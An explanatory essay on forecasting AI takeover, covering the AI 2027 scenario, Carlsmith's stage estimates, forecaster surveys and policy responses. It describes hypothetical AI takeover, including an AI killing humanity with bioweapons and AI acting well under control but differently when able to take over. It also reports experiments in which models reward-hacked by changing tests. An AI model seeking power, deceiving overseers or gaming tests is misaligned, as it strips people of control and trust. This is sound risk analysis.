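*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known detailed scenario. It describes, in instalments of a few months or less, how a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research. AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, and the story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company continues in order to stay ahead of China, and in mid-2030 an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the company pauses to make its AI's reasoning readable, and people survive.

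Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 readers. They said their goal was predictive accuracy, but also called the task "impossible" and compared it to predicting the course of a third world war.

AI 2027 is named for the single most likely year in its forecast for the arrival of advanced AI, but many readers took the title as a claim that advanced AI would probably arrive that year. For example, a forecaster might put 5% on the years before 2027, 20% on 2027, 15% on 2028, 10% on 2029 and the remaining 50% across all later years. 2027 is then the most likely year, but the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is only 25%. In a later discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo recalled that his own median at publication had been 2028 and Lifland's had been 2030 or 2032.

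A written-out scenario will almost certainly be wrong in its details. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that writing one is still useful, because asking what happens next exposes gaps that a general argument can hide. In a later scenario, the group had the United States and China agree to pause AI development. It then noticed that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. So it went back and added an earlier crash programme to develop that technology, and changed its own policy priorities to match.

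The group also admits that scenarios can mislead. A story has to follow one path, so it can't easily show which parts its writers are sure of and which are guesses. Vivid detail makes events seem more likely, although each added detail can only make the whole story less likely.

The dates in *AI 2027* came partly from mathematical models, which a computational physicist examined line by line. One of the models gave about 40% of its weight to a curve on which the time horizon of AI systems keeps doubling, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, even infinitely many doublings take only

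4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years, whether the starting horizon is fifteen minutes or a billionth of a second. The critic also drew two curves that fitted the eleven available measurements about equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite horizon and the other reached a few months.

Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of these criticisms and paid the critic $500, but still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. They also acknowledged an error in a graph they had shared.

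### How the scenario has fared

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress during 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75%. For example, the AI 2027 scenario predicted that the best AI would score 85% on a test of software repair by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue exceeded the forecast of $18 billion, reaching about $20 billion.

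They were grading their own work, but others have rated it nearly as favorably. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites progress at 70–90% of the scenario's predicted pace and ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that had expected slower progress and found the scenario "farfetched" in 2025, wrote a year later that many of the scenario's predictions seemed close to reality.

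In November 2026, one important measure of AI progress was ahead of the scenario's schedule. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. They calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which the scenario had scheduled for five months later. Three months earlier, the chance of this under their most aggressive model had been less than 4%. They now expect an AI that can replace a company's best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development.

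These results are good evidence that Kokotajlo and colleagues understood the trend in AI technology better than most forecasters did. The results are much weaker evidence about either ending, because each ending depends on what a superintelligence would want, what two governments would do and whether anyone could stop an attack.

### Would everyone else stand still?

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, questions the story's AI attack rather than its dates. He objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly change. In the same story, medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029, and he argues that a world capable of that could also protect itself against a virus in 2030.

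The effects of Buterin's defences against an airborne disease multiply. He guesses that cleaner indoor air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate testing and quarantine by 3, and stronger immune defences by 1.5, which together make a factor of 18. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so with these defences even measles would infect at most one new person per case, too few for an outbreak to grow.

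He makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. Software developers with AI that finds bugs can fix them before release. A politician facing a very persuasive AI could have another, slightly weaker AI point out its tricks. The defences wouldn't have to be perfect, because an AI already in a strong position might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

Buterin says that his argument holds only if the leading AI doesn't control local security forces, can't disable everyone's defences by hacking, and hasn't persuaded people that they need no defences. He also says that it is stronger if superintelligence takes longer to arrive. In *AI 2027* superintelligence arrives within months, and people would have to fit filters and sensors in millions of buildings before the attack. An attacker who saw the filters being fitted could also choose another weapon. Buterin's objection is strong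 against the scenario's particular ending and against treating defeat as certain, but it doesn't show that the defences would be ready in time.

### Required steps and alternative routes

A sceptic can list ten things that must all happen for a particular takeover to succeed. If each has an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. A worried forecaster can instead list ten routes to a takeover, any one of which would be enough. If each has a 10% chance and they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

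Both answers depend heavily on whether the steps or routes are independent. The table shows how much the answers can vary if we know only the overall chance of each step or route.

| | If independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten required steps, 80% each | 11% | 0% | 80% |
| Ten alternative routes, 10% each | 65% | 10% | 100% |

If all the steps depend on one thing, such as whether the AI is far more capable than its opponents, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance that all ten succeed could approach 80%. If one safeguard blocks every route whenever it works, ten routes are hardly more dangerous than one.

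A forecast of AI takeover has to include both the possible routes and the steps each one requires. Buterin's defences, for example, lower the chance of one step on one route. They would substantially lower the total chance of takeover only if the same kind of defence worked on the other routes, or if the virus route was by far the most likely.

### Carlsmith's six stages

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first circulated in 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the most careful attempt to estimate the probability of AI takeover by breaking it into stages. He considered AI systems that have advanced skills and make plans that account for how gaining power would help them. He estimated the probability that each stage would happen by 2070, assuming that all the earlier stages had happened.

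| Stage | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
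| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Because Carlsmith gives separate estimates, a reader can see exactly where they disagree with him, which a single figure wouldn't allow. But the result is sensitive to those estimates. Raising each by ten percentage points (and capping the last at 100%) gives about 13%, and lowering each by ten gives 1.6%.

Yudkowsky has criticised this way of forecasting because people who split an event into many stages tend to give each a moderate probability, and the product is then low almost whatever the event is. In August 2015, for instance, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. He gave Trump about a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, and Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has cleared three hurdles is probably stronger than people thought, so the later probabilities should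 have been higher.

Carlsmith was right to state each probability on the assumption that the earlier stages had happened, but it is hard to imagine such a world fully. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The people he asked to review the work gave probabilities for the same kind of catastrophe ranging from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

### What larger groups have said

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether discussion would bring such estimates closer together. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts on particular risks. They forecast alone and in teams, and won rewards for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at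 0.38% and the median AI expert put it at 3%, a gap that months of argument hardly narrowed.

Newer surveys mostly ask about a different event, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. "Rapid" means AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work.

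The Forecasting Research Institute has since put nearly the same question to AI models. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) combines the answers of four leading models, and in September their median was 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050. The experts' figures, without any assumption about the speed of progress, were 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The models forecast about as well as superforecasters on short-term questions, but nobody has tested them over 25 years. They were also trained on what people have written about AI risk, so their answers aren't independent of the human ones.

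| Forecasters | Event | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 5% |
| Four AI models, 2026 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 12.3% |
| 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety, 2026 | Extinction or permanent loss of power before 2100, from any cause | 25% |

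None of these events is exactly an AI takeover. An AI that took control and kept everyone alive would count only in the last row, while a terrorist attack planned with AI's help could count in several rows. The groups are also far from random samples. People who think AI is very dangerous are more likely to work on AI safety, and superforecasters earned that name by accurately forecasting questions that resolved within months or a few years.

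The Forecasting Research Institute found that by mid-2025 both groups in the 2022 tournament had underestimated AI progress, a weakness that bears on these figures. AI researchers have made the same mistake. Todd reports a December 2024 survey in which the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI, to one of those problems.

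Forecasters who underestimated the speed of AI progress should probably raise their estimates of the risk, since the experts' figures are five times higher if progress is rapid. But underestimating what AI can do doesn't mean they also misjudged what goals it will have or how governments will respond. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% may be too low, but that doesn't make an estimate of 25% correct.

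### Are the figures good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who doubted that AI would outperform trained human forecasters, think governments should ignore all estimates of the probability of an AI takeover. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count how often similar events have happened, as insurers do, but nothing similar to an AI takeover has happened. The second is to calculate it from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroid strikes, but there is no such theory of AI. The third is personal judgment, which they regard as a guess that looks more precise than it is.

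A good record on other questions doesn't help much, they argue, because ordinary scoring barely tests small probabilities. Suppose each disaster in a series has a 0.38% chance of happening and a forecaster always says 3%. The error worsens the forecaster's expected Brier score by less than 0.001. It would take a hundred or more comparable cases to tell the two figures apart with any confidence, and no forecaster will ever have that many cases of superintelligence to be scored on.

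This objection is largely correct about the numbers. The probabilities that Carlsmith's reviewers gave differed by a factor of millions, and nobody has shown which reviewers to trust. The objection applies equally to low estimates, so a minister who dismisses the risk because superforecasters said 0.38% is relying on the kind of estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor warn against.

The best reply is that governments can't avoid judging the risk. A government that does nothing about takeover is acting as if the chance were too small to justify a response. Stating the judgment as a number at least lets other people question it. Words are often harder to question because readers can interpret them differently. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, September 2026) reported that the AI researcher Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible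 loss of control "in the very near term". One reader might take this to mean 2% and another 30%. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported a colleague's warning that can't be misread in this way, although the 10% was no better tested.

Forecasters can also check parts of the argument sooner than the whole. For example, Carlsmith's first two stages are that capable systems become affordable and that people want to build them, and events since 2021 have made both look more likely. The later stages are harder to check in advance because an AI that behaves well under human control might behave differently when it could take over.

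Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democracy shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. This is a good reason to require stronger evidence for a ban than for funding research. But it doesn't by itself settle whether a ban is justified, because people who build a superintelligence may also impose a risk that others reasonably reject.

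### What ignorance supports

If nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, nobody can be confident that it would take over or that it would leave people in charge. Ignorance doesn't justify a 50% chance of takeover either, because that number depends on how the outcomes are divided. Treating "takeover" and "no takeover" as equally likely gives 50%, but splitting "no takeover" into "no superintelligence" and "a superintelligence that people control", and treating all three outcomes as equally likely, gives 33% on the same evidence.

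What doubt does do is pull extreme forecasts towards the middle. Suppose an argument convinces you that the chance of a takeover is only 0.1%, but you think there is a one-in-ten chance that the argument is wrong, in which case you would say 20%. Your overall estimate should be

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.1%

which is 21 times higher than the argument's own figure. The same reasoning works against certainty of doom. Someone whose argument gives 99%, but who puts a 40% chance on its being wrong and would then say 5%, should say 61%.

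A forecaster's estimate depends on the probability they start from, and people disagree about that too. One reason to start low is that earlier technologies, from steam engines to nuclear reactors, have never taken control from people. But more capable animals, including humans, have often displaced less capable ones, which is a reason to start higher. A superintelligence would resemble both in some ways, and its unpredictability gives no reason to prefer one comparison to the other.

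### Warnings that change the risk

A forecast of AI takeover can change the events it predicts, and people who issue warnings usually want that. In *AI 2027*, the fatal decision is to make AI systems more capable by letting them think and communicate in strings of numbers that people can't read. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that he hoped real researchers facing the same choice would think, "isn't this the decision that doomed humanity in that AI 2027 thing?" If they do, and choose readable reasoning instead, the scenario will be less accurate because it influenced them.

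People may respond in ways that lower the risk without any such plan. Some members of the 2026 expert panel gave low figures because they expected smaller disasters to prompt strict safeguards before a large one could happen. The reaction to these warnings could be stronger or weaker than they expected. If officials relax because experts predict they will act in time, they may never introduce the safeguards.

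Warnings can also speed up the race. A warning that superintelligence could defeat everyone implies that whoever controls it might rule the world, and some listeners will want to build it first. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in building human-level AI and had been critical to the decision to found OpenAI. Alexander describes a similar danger between governments, in which China might consider attacking American data centres if it expected America to reach superintelligence three months earlier.

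AI systems learn from what people write, so warnings about AI become part of their training data. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu and colleagues tested how documents about one kind of misbehavior affect a model. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating, such as changing a program's tests instead of fixing the program. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents that described Anthropic's Claude as often doing this, and another on documents that described it as not doing this. The first copy cheated more, although the documents included no demonstrations of cheating. Ordinary training afterward removed the most serious cheating.

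In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers. They varied how many training documents described AI systems behaving badly or well, then asked the models what they would do in various situations. More documents about bad behaviour led to more bad choices. Adding documents about good behaviour cut the share of bad choices from 45% to 9%. Later training reduced the differences between the models but didn't remove them.

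So a prediction that AI will betray people could make betrayal slightly more likely. But one experiment used small models answering questions and the other used models cheating at programming, and neither shows that stories could make a superintelligence seek control. The results also suggest that developers can reduce the risk without anyone having to withhold warnings, by removing some of those warnings from the training data or adding many more examples of AI systems behaving well.

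These reactions make it hard to judge a warning afterwards. If no takeover happens, the danger may have been small, or the warning may have worked. Forecasters can reduce this problem by making their forecasts conditional on the safeguards, as in the example of the weak banks.

### Deciding without a trusted probability

A decision-maker often needs to know only whether the risk is above some level. A safety measure is worth its cost if the chance of disaster exceeds

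cost / (share of the risk removed × loss from the disaster)

Suppose, very conservatively, that a takeover would be as bad as losing $100 trillion, a little less than a year of the world's output.

| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Worth it if the risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and testing | $10 billion | 10% | 0.1% |
| A long pause in AI development | $5 trillion | 50% | 10% |

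Someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% and someone who accepts 25% should both pay for the research. They would disagree about the pause, so the dispute over probabilities matters for that decision. The value placed on the loss matters just as much. If a takeover would be ten times as bad as assumed, the pause would be worth it at 1%. The costs and effects in the table are invented, and real estimates would be uncertain, but many decisions will be as clear-cut as the one in the first row.

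Another approach is to look for measures that help in many possible futures. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends this because neither experts nor forecasting methods predict AI reliably. Britain's Government Office for Science does something similar in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which sets out five contrasting futures, built from six major uncertainties, so that officials can test a policy against each. The office deliberately left out anything the British government might do in response, so the scenarios don't depend on the policies they are meant to test.

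Several of Buterin's defences would be useful even if no AI ever tried to take over. Clean indoor air would prevent ordinary flu, and secure software would stop human criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise favour policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. But measures that help in every scenario may not be enough in the worst one. Some choices also can't be hedged well. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 should try to change laws now, while someone who expects it in 2055 might do more good by training researchers.

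Governments and companies can also agree in advance to act when a measurement crosses a threshold, such as when an AI can do most of a laboratory's research without help. They would then act on what has already happened instead of on a forecast of 2030. This works only if the measurement is good and the response is fast enough. Governments can sometimes move quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that in June 2026 the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's newest models soon after their release. But a threshold that would give a year's warning at the old rate of progress gives only six months if progress doubles in speed, and METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has already doubled.
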